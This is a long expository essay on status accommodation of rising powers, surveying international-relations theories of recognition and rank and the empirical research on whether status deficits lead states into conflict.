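# Status accommodation of rising powers as an alternative to sharing material capabilities

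## What is status accommodation, and how does it differ from sharing capabilities?

Status accommodation is an established power's acceptance of a rising power's claim to a higher rank among states. An established power is already at the top of the international order, as Britain was in 1890 and the United States is now. A rising power is a state whose economic and military weight is growing towards that level. Acceptance may take the form of public recognition, a seat in an important body, a larger share of votes, or a part in writing rules. Sharing capabilities means giving the rising power some of the material means of power: weapons, money, territory and technology, and the hardware and knowledge needed to make them. A state can use a fleet it acquires even if other governments don't respect that state, whereas a seat at a conference has value only because other governments treat it as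 a mark of rank or let its holder influence the outcome.

### Status and recognition

In *Status in World Politics*, Paul, Larson and Wohlforth (2014) define status as collective beliefs about how a state ranks on attributes that other states value, including wealth, military strength, culture and diplomatic influence. Status can mean membership in a club, such as the society of sovereign states or the much smaller circle of great powers, or a state's position within that club. Prussia belonged to the great powers but ranked low among them. After unification in 1871 and the industrialisation that followed, German elites were no longer satisfied with membership alone. They wanted at least equality with Britain, so they sought colonies and built a battle fleet.

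Macdonald and Parent (2021), in *The Status of Status in World Politics*, a review of four books, find that the usual definition of status hides a tension between these two forms. This matters to a government making an offer, because admission to a club can satisfy a state that wants to enter but do very little for one that wants to lead.

A state's status depends on more than its army and economy. Paul and colleagues point out that France and the Republic of China obtained vetoes in the United Nations Security Council after the Second World War because the existing great powers treated them as great powers, not because of their resources. Status also depends on what each government believes other governments believe, so one state cannot confer it alone. It is scarce, because the title of great power would mean nothing if every state held it. Clubs ease this scarcity somewhat, since a middle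 power can join the great powers without displacing an existing member.

Recognition means the words or acts by which other states accept a claim to status. Governments express it through what scholars call status markers, such as state visits, summit meetings, permanent membership of the Security Council, the leadership of international organisations and the hosting of major sports events. Because these markers are visible, researchers can count them. According to Krakowski's review of Marina Duque's book *The Making of International Status*, Duque maps status through the network of embassies between states. Duque argues that status gradually became separate from material resources after the nineteenth century, and that closeness to the Western core became central to it. On this account, states that develop nuclear weapons to win recognition rarely gain much by doing so. If Duque is right,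 a state's status can change without a matching change in its capabilities, as it must if other states are to offer one in place of the other.

### Two definitions of accommodation

Paul (2016), in *The accommodation of rising powers in world politics*, defines accommodation broadly as a rising power receiving the "status and perks" of a great power. These often include a sphere of influence, a region where other powers accept the rising power's leading role or at least choose not to contest it by force. Under this definition, the two powers need not be friends and may go on competing, and the established power need not give up its own position. But peace alone is not enough, because two unequal states can live at peace without any change in rank.

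Accommodation in this sense comes in degrees. Britain fully accommodated the United States in the decades around 1900, accepting it as a leader in both security and economic affairs. This case is disputed, however. *Global Peaceful Change and Accommodation of Rising Powers* (Paul, 2017) reports Ali Zeren and John Hall's argument that the United States pushed its way into the British order. The Western powers partially accommodated the Soviet Union after 1945. They dealt with it in the postwar political institutions and in practice respected its bloc, but it stayed outside the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and neither side accommodated the other economically. Paul calls American policy towards India since 2005 symbolic accommodation, which may or may not lead to something more substantial. Brazil is accepted to some extent as a leading power in its region, but much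 less beyond it. At the opposite extreme from the American case, established powers largely shut the People's Republic of China out of international forums until the early 1970s.

Paul's definition makes the policy hard to test because it requires the accommodated state to be content with what it has obtained. A state that receives a seat and then goes to war over its rank therefore does not count as accommodated, which makes the claim that accommodation produces peace partly true by definition.

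The political scientist Steven Ward avoids this difficulty with a narrower definition in *Status, stratified rights, and accommodation in international relations* (2020). He treats accommodation as behaviour that signals to a status seeker whether its claims to stratified rights are valid. Stratified rights belong only to states of a certain rank. Only five members of the United Nations, for instance, may veto a Security Council resolution, though all may speak in the General Assembly. The theorist Hedley Bull, whom Paul and colleagues cite, described the basic right of this kind as the right to help decide matters that affect the peace and security of the whole international system.

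Under Ward's definition, the size of a concession matters less than its meaning. A summit may accommodate a rising power if the host treats the visitor as an equal, while a large payment may not if the payer presents it as charity. The established power does not fully control how its actions are interpreted. It may refuse a request because of an unrelated interest, and the rising power may take the refusal as a judgement on its rank. Ward's own example is the American denial of Japan's claims to equal status in the decades before the Second World War.

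### From ceremony to weapons

Established powers have granted rising ones many things, only some purely symbolic. The easiest to grant are respectful forms and titles. When Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump received him with a military review in the Rose Garden and spoke warmly of their friendship. The Associated Press, in *Trump lays out the pomp for Xi but says little* (2026), noted that Trump said little about the tensions between the two countries. Such ceremony gives the visitor no new power, and the host can withhold it next time.

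Admission to a club lasts longer. The Group of Seven industrial democracies became the Group of Eight in the late 1990s when it admitted Russia. Russia gained a regular place at the summits but no binding vote, since the group has none. Votes and offices give a state more than membership alone. In 1971 the People's Republic of China took over China's permanent seat on the Security Council, which carries a veto. A role in writing rules can matter even more. Paul observes that the five great powers in the Concert of Europe, the system of consultation that followed the Napoleonic Wars, could sit in Vienna and settle other peoples' frontiers.

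A sphere of influence gives a state more freedom to act across a whole region. Graefrath (2026), in *Accommodation*, cites the European powers' acceptance of American predominance in the Western Hemisphere under the Monroe Doctrine. States can go further by sharing technology and weapons. The nuclear cooperation agreement that the United States and India announced in 2005 opened civilian nuclear trade to India, which had built nuclear weapons outside the non-proliferation treaty.

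Votes and spheres of influence fall in the middle of this range because they bring power as well as rank. Russia, for example, has used its veto to deny United Nations approval for Western measures against Syria. Smaller changes in voting rights may give a state much less power than a veto does. He, Wivel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding change in times of crises* that new voting shares at the IMF do not in themselves transform the financial order, but that it would be transformed if China took over the Fund's leadership and introduced lending without conditions.

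When one power grants another a sphere of influence, other countries usually bear the loss. If the United States accepted Chinese control of the waters and resources inside the Nine-Dash Line, the boundary of China's claims in the South China Sea, the losers would include the Philippines, Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei. Paul thinks smaller states now resist such bargains more effectively than they once did. Publicity can also make them fail. In 1935 Britain and France were ready to offer Mussolini about a third of Ethiopia in return for an alliance against Hitler, until a French newspaper printed the plan and the outcry forced the British foreign secretary to resign.

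Technology transfers can also confer status as well as material benefits. The agreement with India required the United States to relax a strict non-proliferation policy and to treat India in practice as a nuclear-armed state, which Paul and colleagues count as a symbol of accommodation. Paul says the deal both freed India from sanctions and gave it the status it sought.

One way to separate status from material capability is to imagine a grant made in secret. A secret shipment of missiles would have its full military value but would not raise the recipient's rank as long as it stayed secret. Secret recognition would be worth very little, because status consists of shared beliefs. Most grants between these extremes would lose only part of their value.

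Material capabilities can also be symbols of status. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz told the Kaiser that Germany needed a great battle fleet to secure its place among the world powers, and Paul and colleagues suggest that China may be building aircraft carriers precisely because they are so expensive. A government that wants a fleet chiefly as proof of rank might accept another proof, such as a title, but a title can't replace a fleet it wants for protecting its trade or defeating an enemy.

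### Power transition theory

Interest in accommodation owes much to power transition theory, which the political scientist A.F.K. Organski set out in 1958. The theory holds that war between great powers is most likely when a rising state nears parity with the dominant one and is dissatisfied with the existing order. Graham Allison later popularised this danger as the "Thucydides Trap", after the Athenian historian of the Peloponnesian War. Xi asked Trump in Beijing in May 2026 whether their two countries could overcome it, as The Wire China's *The United States and China Are Leaving a Dangerous Vacuum* (2026) recounts. An established power has few acceptable ways to stop a rising state's growth, but it can try to reduce that state's dissatisfaction through accommodation. In an earlier book discussed by Wohlforth, Bajpai and colleagues (2019) in *H-Diplo ISSF Round Table*, Ward argues that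 blocked claims to status are part of the reason some states turn against orders under which they are growing richer and safer. Paul finds power transition theory too deterministic to guide policy and objects that it focuses on pairs of states and neglects third parties. The Cold War also ended without a war between the superpowers, and He and colleagues expect nuclear deterrence to restrain the United States and China as well.

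### Accommodation and appeasement

Opponents of accommodation often call it appeasement and point to Munich. In September 1938 British prime minister Neville Chamberlain agreed to let Hitler take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. Within months German troops marched into Prague, and in September 1939 Germany attacked Poland. Paul distinguishes the two policies by the behavior of the state making the demands, and says appeasement usually occurs when that state does not stop where it should. But this may become clear only afterwards. Paul himself says the British expected Hitler to settle for some concessions, as earlier great powers had done, and did not grasp how large his aims were.

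Graefrath, writing for Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, defends accommodation in a much wider sense, as making concessions to a rival to avoid conflict. Graefrath argues that this policy is most attractive when the issue is vital to the rival but of limited importance to the United States, and when the rival's aims are probably limited. Graefrath thinks Taiwan and Ukraine both meet these conditions. Many others would disagree, and Graefrath accepts that nobody can be certain of a rival's ambitions or rule out that they will grow.

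Status accommodation grants a rising power things such as recognition or a seat in a consultative body, whereas the Munich agreement and much of what Graefrath proposes transfer material capabilities. The Sudetenland strengthened Germany by giving it territory, people, industry and border fortifications. Status concessions leave the military balance roughly unchanged, so an established power that misjudges its rival loses less if the rival's aims prove unlimited. This protection weakens as the grants move towards spheres of influence and technology.

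Offering a rival standing, meaning a recognised place in a body or relationship with whatever voice comes with it, is attractive in large part because it carries less risk than sharing the means of power, which the rival might otherwise seek. There is at least one apparent precedent. Oh (2025), in *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936*, argues that Japan's leaders accepted reduced naval strength between 1921 and 1930 in exchange for higher status. Whether such a bargain could work elsewhere depends on how the state values standing relative to capabilities. Standing is a substitute for capabilities if the state will accept it instead of them, and a complement if it is worth little without them. The question of whether recognition, seats, votes and a part in writing the rules can replace technology and weapons now extends to artificial intelligence, where China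 has sought a larger voice in governance while the United States restricts its access to advanced chips.

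## Why would recognition change what a rising power does?

Whether a rising power would accept status in place of weapons or technology depends on why it wants status. Larson and Paul point out in *Status and World Order* that most of what political scientists believe about rising and declining powers assumes that states care only about prosperity and security. On that assumption, a state that is growing richer and safer should leave the existing order alone, and a title that brings neither wealth nor safety should make no difference to it. Several scholars have proposed that granting or refusing recognition itself changes a state's behaviour, but they disagree about how, and so about what an established power would have to offer.

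### Joining, competing or excelling elsewhere

In *Quest for Status*, the political scientists Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko apply social identity theory to nations. The psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner set out the theory in the 1970s. It holds that people draw part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to, so they compare their own group with others and want it to come out well. A state's leaders and citizens likewise compare it with a higher-ranked group, such as the Western great powers, and look for a remedy if they think it ranks too low.

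A state that wants higher status has three options. It can try to join the higher-status group by adopting its values and practices, as Catherine the Great did when she tried to westernise Russia. It can compete by trying to equal or overtake the leading states on the measures that already count, usually through arms, colonies or war. Or it can try to persuade others to value a different measure on which it does well, a strategy that Larson and Shevchenko call social creativity.

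The established powers influence this choice because each path succeeds only if the higher-ranked states eventually accept the result. Joining makes sense while the club admits new members, and creativity works if the leading states credit the new kind of achievement. When the club looks closed, Larson and Shevchenko expect the rising state to give up both peaceful paths and compete. An established power should therefore keep entry open to a state that wants to join and acknowledge the contributions of one that wants to excel elsewhere. *Status Seekers* (Larson and Shevchenko 2010) recommended this kind of diplomacy towards China and Russia. The United States needed both countries' help but could not appeal to shared liberal values, since neither belonged to the Western community.

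On this account, granting a rising power status without sharing material capabilities has a good chance of working. A state can gain rank through diplomacy, culture or help with common problems without matching the leading states' forces, and the established power gives up little by offering praise and offices. The approach would fail with a government that thinks only military strength earns respect, because it would regard credit for anything else as an inferior substitute.

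### Does refusal cause competition?

Steven Ward argues in *Lost in Translation* (2017) that the psychology does not support the link between a closed club and competition, and he traces the problem to the term "impermeable." In social identity theory, a boundary between groups is impermeable when individuals cannot leave a low-ranked group for a higher one. A factory worker who cannot become a manager, for example, may join other workers in trying to improve their shared position. Larson and Shevchenko applied the idea to world politics, treating the state as the individual and the great powers as the group it wants to join. But a finding about individuals who cannot change groups does not show what a whole group will do when another group refuses to admit it.

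In the original theory, people who can't leave their group try to raise its rank together. They choose between competition and creativity depending on whether they think they can change the ranking on the measures everyone already values. Ward concludes that states compete geopolitically only when their governments see geopolitically important resources as marks of status and their leaders believe they can change how status is distributed. Refusal by the established powers isn't required. The timing of the two best-known cases supports Ward. Germany began building its battle fleet and overseas empire in the 1890s, almost two decades before German elites gave up hope of British acceptance. Japan also began its empire well before it concluded that its path to higher status was blocked.

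If Ward is right, recognition alone will not stop a rising power from building up its capabilities as long as rank depends on capabilities and the state can acquire them. The established power would also have to change what other states admire, which it cannot do by itself.

Ward had argued that the usual version of social identity theory explains only how states seek a better place within an order, not why some reject the order altogether. Anne Clunan, a political scientist who has used the theory to study Russia, defended it in the roundtable that Wohlforth and colleagues held on Ward's book. She argued that the theory already covers attempts to overturn a ranking. On this reading, people act on their own view of whether the ranking is stable and legitimate, and they are most likely to compete when they think it is neither. A German in the 1900s did not need to experience a British rebuff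 to want to compete, only to think Britain's primacy shaky or undeserved. In Clunan's view, Ward gives too much weight to how outsiders behave and too little to how a group sees itself.

Ward answered from Tajfel's own writing, in which a group that wants a higher rank must first believe in its new image and then get outsiders to accept it. If belief were enough, a state could declare itself a great power and would have little reason to quarrel with anyone about it. Tajfel's text supports Ward on this point. But Clunan also argued that a state can start competing for rank before anyone has refused it anything. That argument still holds, and Ward largely accepts it. Both scholars expect less from accommodation than Larson and Shevchenko do, because some rising powers will compete however well the established powers treat them.

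### How blocked ambitions strengthen hardliners

Refusing to recognize a rising power's status may make competition more dangerous even if it does not start it. Ward's *Status and the Challenge of Rising Powers* (2017) distinguishes three kinds of revisionism, the attempt to overturn the rules or the ranking of the existing order. A distributive revisionist wants a larger share of something, such as territory, power or rank, but accepts the rules. A normative revisionist is content with its share but objects to the rules and institutions. A radical revisionist wants a larger share and rejects the rules and institutions. States make distributive demands for many reasons, including economic need and security. Ward tries to explain why some shift to radical demands, which is puzzling when a state has prospered under the order it now attacks.

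If people in a rising power see enough foreign acts as denials of its rank, they may conclude that the international order itself bars the country from higher status, and that no amount of patience or good conduct will change this. A bar based on race is the clearest example. Ward calls this belief status immobility and compares it to a glass ceiling. It makes people angry and changes which policies politicians can defend in public. Ministers who recommend working through existing institutions begin to look naive, and nationalists who want to leave those institutions gain credibility.

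Policy can then change because the leaders come to share the hardliners' view, adopt hardline policies to stay in office, or are replaced by hardliners. The state may then do things that bring it no material gain. Ward's main example is Japan's withdrawal from the League of Nations in 1933. Ward reads such an act as a protest, since by then the state no longer expects the other powers to accept its claim.

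Ward (2019), in *Logics of stratified identity management in world politics*, develops this into a general objection to theories that treat a state as a single person with feelings about its rank. People within a country differ in psychology, interests and position, so the same snub may lead one to recommend copying the leading states and another to recommend defying them.

On this account, recognition changes a rising power's behaviour by shifting its domestic debate. Hardliners lose evidence for their case, and moderates can show that patience brings results. A visible seat in an international institution might achieve this with little material concession. But refusing to share capabilities can have the opposite effect. If the public sees a ban on some technology as a judgement on the country's rank, hardliners regain the evidence that the seat was meant to remove. Recognition would not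 end the demand for capabilities either, because that demand also has causes other than status.

Some audiences may reject even a generous offer. Ward cites the Chinese author Liu Mingfu, who wrote that promoting China to "copilot" would only help America remain the pilot. Ward groups Liu with nationalists who think foreign powers owe China respect for past humiliations, and contrasts them with "Globalists" who care more about the material benefits of the existing order. A role under American leadership might please the Globalists but offend the nationalists, so its effect would depend on which group had more influence in Beijing.

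Clunan doubts that hardliners matter as much as Ward thinks. Wohlforth and colleagues record Clunan's argument that nationalists played no significant part in Russia's turn away from accommodation with the West in the mid-1990s. In Clunan's account, former doves and centrists changed sides because Russia's own leaders had failed to act like leaders of a great power. Ward replied that a theory of rising powers need not fit Russia, which was declining, and that NATO's interventions in the Balkans may also have mattered. Clunan's example still suggests that foreign governments can do little about disappointment that begins with a country's own leaders.

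### When refusal makes arms look threatening

Michelle Murray's theory gives more attention to how the established power interprets what it sees. In a public Carnegie Council conversation, *The Struggle for Recognition in International Relations, with Michelle Murray* (2019), Murray explained that a state cannot become a great power by declaring itself one. It needs other states to confirm that identity, and it can never be sure they will. Murray calls the resulting anxiety social insecurity.

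Leaders cope with this anxiety by doing what great powers visibly do. They acquire the weapons that mark a great power in their period (battleships in 1900, aircraft carriers now), and they claim a sphere of influence and a part in major international negotiations. Murray calls these "symbolic material practices". A battleship gives leaders physical evidence of an identity that other states have not yet confirmed. Those states have reason to worry, because the battleship can also be used against them.

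An established power's response depends on whether it recognises the newcomer. If it does, it sees the newcomer's fleet as something a great power is entitled to and treats any dispute over it as negotiable. If it refuses, it sees the same fleet as part of a plan to overturn the order and responds with its own build-up. Murray therefore says that revisionism is "in the eye of the beholder". In the years before 1914, Britain treated each new German battleship as a threat but came to accept the American fleet, although the United States was also seizing territory. *The Status of Status in World Politics*, a review essay by Macdonald and Parent, describes Murray as treating the failure to recognise rising powers as the primary cause of such spirals.

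Murray thinks recognition comes more easily when two states see themselves as members of one community, as British and American leaders did when they began to speak of a common Anglo-Saxon identity. But if a shared identity produced both the recognition and the peace, recognition itself may have contributed little. Clunan, discussing Ward's use of the same case, suggests another possibility, that Britain cared more about its role as a balancer among other powers than about policing the Western Hemisphere.

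Of the four theories, Murray's gives the least support to offering standing instead of capabilities. Weapons help to make a rising power recognisable as a great power, and recognition makes those weapons legitimate, but a recognised power still needs them. Murray's example is that recognising a great power means telling it that it is entitled to an aircraft carrier. A rising power that felt secure in its rank might arm less, but Murray expects every rising power to arm to some degree, and much of the benefit of recognition comes from the established power's calmer reaction to this arming. An established power that called a rival its equal while trying to deny it great-power equipment would contradict itself, and the rival would have good reason to judge it by its policy instead of its statements.

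Murray also sets a high standard for what counts as recognition. Murray calls American engagement with China socialisation rather than recognition, because it was meant to bring China into an order that the United States led and defined. A seat under rules already written in Washington would probably fall short for the same reason. *The Struggle for Recognition in International Relations* (Spoolstra, 2020), a summary of a lecture by Murray, lists three tentative proposals. The United States could reconsider its idea of global leadership, work with China as an equal partner on shared problems, and offer China some of the markers of a great power. The last would need the agreement of other parties, such as the United Nations.

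### Accepting costs in return for equality

Institutional Status Theory, developed by Rohan Mukherjee of the London School of Economics, is the theory most favourable to an exchange of capabilities for standing. *Conceptual Foundations* (Mukherjee 2022) defines status as a role that carries symbolic equality with higher-ranked states, rather than as a set of valued attributes. Under this definition, a state could be an equal of the great powers with fewer ships.

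As a state rises, it begins to see itself as a major power and looks for confirmation in the institutions that manage international affairs. According to LSE Review of Books' *Q&A with Dr Rohan Mukherjee on Ascending Order*, whether it finds that confirmation depends on an institution's openness and procedural fairness. Openness is how easily a newcomer can become one of the institution's leaders. The IMF is relatively open because its rules tie votes to economic weight, while the Security Council is closed to new permanent members. Procedural fairness is how impartially the institution treats the rising power relative to the great powers. The General Assembly, where each country has one vote, is fairer than the Security Council, where some members have vetoes.

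If an institution is open and fair, Mukherjee expects a rising power to follow its rules even when some of them harm its material interests, because cooperation earns it equality. LSE's *Rising powers and their desire for status* (2022) compares the rising power to a successful professional who makes sacrifices to enter an exclusive club and in return expects equal treatment and a chance to lead it. If the institution is closed or unfair, the state changes its strategy. In the chapter *Institutional Status Theory* (2022), Mukherjee names four strategies, one for each combination of openness and fairness.

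| | Fair procedures | Unfair procedures |
|---|---|---|
| **Leadership open to newcomers** | Cooperate: accept the rules, including costly ones | Reframe: seek new rules that put the state on an equal footing |
| **Leadership closed to newcomers** | Expand: seek wider qualifications for leadership | Challenge: protest against the institution or undermine it |

Resentment can lead a state to refuse even rules that would benefit it. Mukherjee argues that the United States did this when it rejected the Declaration of Paris, an 1856 agreement on war at sea. Mukherjee's main example of cooperation that required sacrifice is Japan's acceptance of naval limits in the 1920s.

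In Mukherjee's theory, a rising power may accept fewer capabilities in return for status, but only if the arrangement is open and fair. Openness requires that a seat come with a path to leadership, and fairness requires that any rule restricting the rising power also restrict the leading states. An established power would therefore undermine its own offer of a seat if it denied the newcomer a technology it kept for itself. The newcomer would be more likely to accept a limit that bound both sides.

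Even willing parties may disagree about who should move first. In 9DASHLINE's *In Conversation with Dr Rohan Mukherjee* (2023), Mukherjee says that the great powers expect a rising state to earn membership by supporting the order, while the rising state will not support an order in which it has no share. He calls both positions rational. Neither side can easily give way, because the one that moves first may get nothing in return.

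The theory is difficult to test because openness and fairness depend on who is judging. The Security Council is closed to India, which wants a permanent seat, but Mukherjee counts it as relatively open and fair from the viewpoint of China, which has one. This is reasonable, but researchers then need evidence of what a government thought of an institution besides how it behaved there. Otherwise any challenge to the institution would count as proof that it had seemed unfair. A critical reviewer of *Ascending Order*, Mukherjee's book presenting the theory, finds its central claim familiar because Larson and Shevchenko had already argued that unjust exclusion from an elite club can turn a state against the order.

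John Oates raises a different objection in a review of *Ascending Order* (2023). In all three of the book's historical cases, the rising power complained about injustice as well as its own rank. The United States disliked the monarchical principles of the European order, Japan opposed racial discrimination, and India condemned "nuclear apartheid", a system that allowed only some states to have nuclear weapons. A state that objects to a principle may not be satisfied with a high place in an institution that still applies it.

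### Status as a means to security and wealth

The materialist explanation is simpler. Recognition brings a state deference and therefore influence, which it can use to get better terms of trade, more allies and more freedom to act, making it safer and richer. Clunan describes this as the usual realist view, in which status is another resource for gaining power. Many markers of status, including battleships, nuclear weapons and spheres of influence, also add to a state's strength directly. The older theories that Clunan examines in the chapter *Why Status Matters in World Politics* hold that a power transition stays peaceful only while the rising state keeps profiting from the existing order.

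If a rising power values standing for the influence it brings, a veto is worth far more to it than an honorary title. Standing could replace capabilities only if that influence were worth at least as much as the capabilities the state gave up. This would be hard to achieve with a technology that both its army and its economy depended on.

Historical evidence rarely separates status motives from material ones. Kanti Bajpai, another contributor to the roundtable, asks whether China is building aircraft carriers for protection or for recognition as a great power, and finds that neither scholars nor governments can easily tell. Bajpai also points out that Ward begins each case by doubting material motives and ends by conceding that they played a part. Ward replies that the book explains only the moments when states abandoned caution, and does not try to divide their whole foreign policy between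 status and security. This is a fair defence of the book, but it doesn't help a government that needs to know how much a rival would give up for a seat, because that depends on how much each motive matters to the rival.

China may be a case where material interests matter more. Xiaoyu Pu, also writing in the 2019 Wohlforth and colleagues roundtable, suggested that Chinese fears of American "technological containment" could lead the country to build a separate economic order. China would then be responding to a denial of its interests, not its status. Pu added that China, already a great power, sometimes worries that others rate it too highly.

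Ward doubts that a state would turn against the whole international order only because its material interests were blocked, since the attempt could easily destroy more wealth than it gained. Ward thinks claims to status are different because they are often hard to divide and they stir up anger at home. This argument is persuasive for a challenge as destructive as a major war. But a state that cannot buy a technology has much less drastic responses, such as developing its own or finding another supplier, and material interest is enough to explain them.

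A state's material position may also affect how it seeks status. *Fears of Falling Short versus Anxieties of Decline* (2020) argues that rising and declining states differ in the risks they will take for status and in how much they value gaining more of it. It uses this difference to explain why Russia has been more confrontational than China.

The best evidence comes from cases in which a state had to choose between status and material advantage. A government's decision to give up warships in order to be treated as an equal is hard to explain on materialist grounds, unless it could not have afforded the warships anyway. If status is what rising powers want most, it is equally hard to explain why one would turn down a prestigious seat because the seat carries no influence.

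## How strong is the evidence that states act on status?

Most systematic research on status tests whether states that receive less recognition than they expect are more likely to start conflicts. The best-known test is in the political scientist Jonathan Renshon's 2016 article "Status Deficits and War", and he returned to it in his 2017 book *Fighting for Status*. Renshon was trying to settle an old disagreement among researchers about "status inconsistency", their term for a mismatch between a state's military and industrial capacity and the number of diplomats it received.

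Studies of status inconsistency and conflict reached conflicting results, as Renshon (2017) recounts in the introduction to his book. Wallace found that greater inconsistency among 26 states between 1820 and 1964 was followed by more war fifteen years later. Ray found no relationship among ten European powers. East found that inconsistency went with less conflict between 1946 and 1965, and Volgy and Mayhall found that the relationship was positive until 1964 and negative afterwards. Some of this disagreement probably arises because the studies covered different states and periods, and because some measured the whole international system while others measured individual countries.

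### Status deficits and the start of conflicts

Renshon ranks states by status using records of which states post diplomats to which others. He applies PageRank, the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages. Each state passes a share of its score to every state where it posts diplomats, and the calculation repeats until the scores stop changing. Missions from high-status states therefore count for more. Older counts gave a diplomat from Togo the same weight as one from the United States, as Renshon explains in Levy, Barnhart and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23* (2019), a discussion of his book.

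A second algorithm uses diplomatic ties to sort states into communities of peers, because Renshon doubts that a small Pacific island competes for rank with Britain. Renshon also ranks states by material capabilities, as a proxy for the status each state thinks it deserves. The status deficit is the capability rank minus the status rank within the community.

Suppose a community has eight states, ranked from 1 (lowest) to 8 (highest). State A ranks 7 in capabilities but only 3 in status, so its status deficit is 7 − 3 = 4. If several well-regarded governments opened embassies in A's capital and this raised its status rank to 6, the deficit would fall to 1, even though A's army and economy had not changed. In principle, status accommodation would appear in the data as this kind of drop in the deficit.

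After controlling for other influences, Renshon finds that states with a status deficit are "overwhelmingly more likely" than satisfied states to start militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The pattern holds at every level of intensity up to war. Deficits measured within a state's community predict conflict better than deficits measured in a single worldwide ranking. Winning a conflict raises a state's status, so Renshon sees these conflicts as deliberate attempts to change other states' beliefs, and rejects the older view that they are outbursts of frustration.

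These are associations, and other causes could produce them. Robert Trager, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, points out that a growing deficit may reflect growing power. If State A's industry expanded until it ranked 8 in capabilities, its deficit would rise from 4 to 5 even if no government treated it differently. A conflict that followed might result from the shift in power, as power transition theory holds, rather than from status. Renshon recognises that a hidden factor could also affect both embassies and war. Two governments that stop trusting each other may withdraw their diplomats and become more likely to fight, even if neither cares about its rank.

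### Does the pattern hold for great powers?

The results are weakest for major powers, the states that matter most to accommodation. Kathleen Powers, another reviewer, notes that status deficits within a community seem to have no effect on whether major powers start disputes. A separate analysis that compared major powers only with one another gave a different result, and Powers considers the findings for this group unstable. In his reply, also printed in Levy and colleagues, Renshon accepts that the link between dissatisfaction and war is stronger for small states than for major powers.

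Trager adds that the book's results show no effect of status deficits before the First World War, when historians usually think governments cared most about prestige. Renshon writes in the *Introduction* that the effect does not change significantly over time. Both can be true, because the estimate for one period may be statistically indistinguishable from zero and still not differ significantly from the estimates for later periods. But then the statistics provide little support for the nineteenth-century cases on which much of the theory rests.

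The rankings sometimes look wrong. For 1817, they put Bavaria first in the world and England fifth, two years after the Congress of Vienna, where England was a leading power and Bavaria barely took part. They rank Prussia fifth in a community of German states, although it was competing with the great powers for influence. Renshon concedes that the algorithm places each state in only one community a year and so misses states that want to join a group whose members have not accepted them. Many rising powers are in this position.

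Seulah Choi, in the *Journal of Peace Research*, addresses this problem with a method that lets a state belong to several overlapping communities. Choi finds "no clear consensus" in earlier work on status and conflict, and proposes instead that states become dissatisfied when their standing deteriorates over time, whether or not it matches their capabilities. Over nearly 200 years of disputes, states that became less embedded in several diplomatic communities were significantly more likely to start conflicts. This is better evidence about states losing recognition than about rising ones, because Choi's measure would not count a power that was gaining diplomatic ties as dissatisfied, even if it thought it was gaining them too slowly.

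### What embassies measure

All of these studies depend on the assumption that sending diplomats to a country expresses respect for it. Duque (2018), in *Recognizing International Status*, examines why governments send diplomats, using statistical models of the embassy network in which each tie can depend on the others. Duque finds that two social processes drive recognition, while a state's own attributes do not directly drive it. One process is self-reinforcement, in which states that already have recognition attract more. The other is social closure, in which recognition depends on a state's existing relationships and its similarity to the states granting it.

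If Duque is right, recognition by an established power could matter beyond its direct effect, because other governments would follow. But social closure would limit how much status a rising power could gain by becoming richer or better armed. It would also limit how much one sympathetic government could help a state that other high-status states regarded as an outsider.

Governments also open embassies for reasons unrelated to respect. Kinne (2014) finds, like Duque, that states send missions to countries that already host many, but notes that this helps them learn what other governments are doing. Teorell (2017), in a preliminary study of nineteenth-century diplomacy, finds that governments tended to recognise states that existed in fact, and that similar regimes and strategic self-interest explain most of the rest. An embassy may therefore show that a country is useful, well connected or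 similar to the sender, and only sometimes that others rank it highly.

Embassies are also a crude measure of the concessions that established powers make. A rising power might gain votes in a financial institution or a part in drafting a treaty without gaining any embassies in its capital. In a University of Chicago master's thesis, *Remeasuring Status in the International Relations*, Yu (2025) tries to broaden the measure by calculating two scores for states between 1960 and 2015. One covers diplomatic recognition and prestige, and the other covers attributes, including material capabilities and integration into international institutions. The scores are distinct but correlated, and the mismatches between them generally shrank over the period. Yet Yu counts institutional integration as an attribute of the state, whereas theories of accommodation treat a seat in an institution as something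 other states grant. A state that gained many seats but no embassies would therefore look more dissatisfied on Yu's scores.

Historians can look for status motives in what leaders said, but leaders use words such as "prestige" loosely. On 24 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, told fellow ministers that Russia would fall to second place among the powers if it failed to protect Serbia. Renshon takes this as evidence that Russia's decision was mostly about status. Jack Levy, who introduced the roundtable, points out that in a report to the tsar the next day Sazonov said little about status and argued that Austrian control of the Balkans would threaten the balance of power. Levy interprets the worry about prestige as concern for Russia's reputation for resolve, and so for its future influence.

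### An experiment with political and military leaders

An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by changing how much people worry about status and then observing what they do. Renshon (2015), in *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, tested 77 participants in a Harvard programme for senior officials and 64 Boston-area adults with similar backgrounds. Most of the officials were senior civil servants or military officers around the rank of colonel, and some of the officers were being considered for promotion to general or admiral.

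Renshon randomly assigned each person one of three writing tasks. Some imagined losing status among their colleagues, some imagined gaining it, and the rest described a typical working day. Everyone then played the "Island Game" for real money. Players started with half of an island and 100 soldiers worth ten cents each. In each round, they could stop and cash in their remaining soldiers or commit up to fifteen to try to gain land. The prize for capturing the whole island was $200. Renshon had rigged the game so that players lost ground in every round, and nobody won the prize. The number of soldiers a player spent measured how much that player would invest in a losing war.

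People who had written about losing status spent more on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect depended on how much power people had in their own lives, which Renshon measured by their group, the number of people they had managed and how powerful they felt. After writing about losing status, people with little power spent more than average and powerful people spent less. Among those who had written about a typical day, power had no detectable effect on spending.

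This is weaker support than the article's summary suggests when it reports "strong evidence" that fear of losing status impairs decisions. The experiment spread 141 people over six combinations of group and writing task, about two dozen in each, and Renshon had no clear prediction beforehand about the effect of power. The task also threatened people's rank at work, not their country's rank in the world. Renshon assumes that leaders feel a threat to their country as a threat to themselves, and accepts that the experiment overstates the effect of national threats if leaders feel them less strongly than personal ones.

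The subjects most like real decision-makers were also the least affected. Renshon argues that leaders who believe their country is weak or declining may still react as the less powerful subjects did. That is plausible, but it makes the result harder to apply to a rising power, whose leaders may feel stronger every year.

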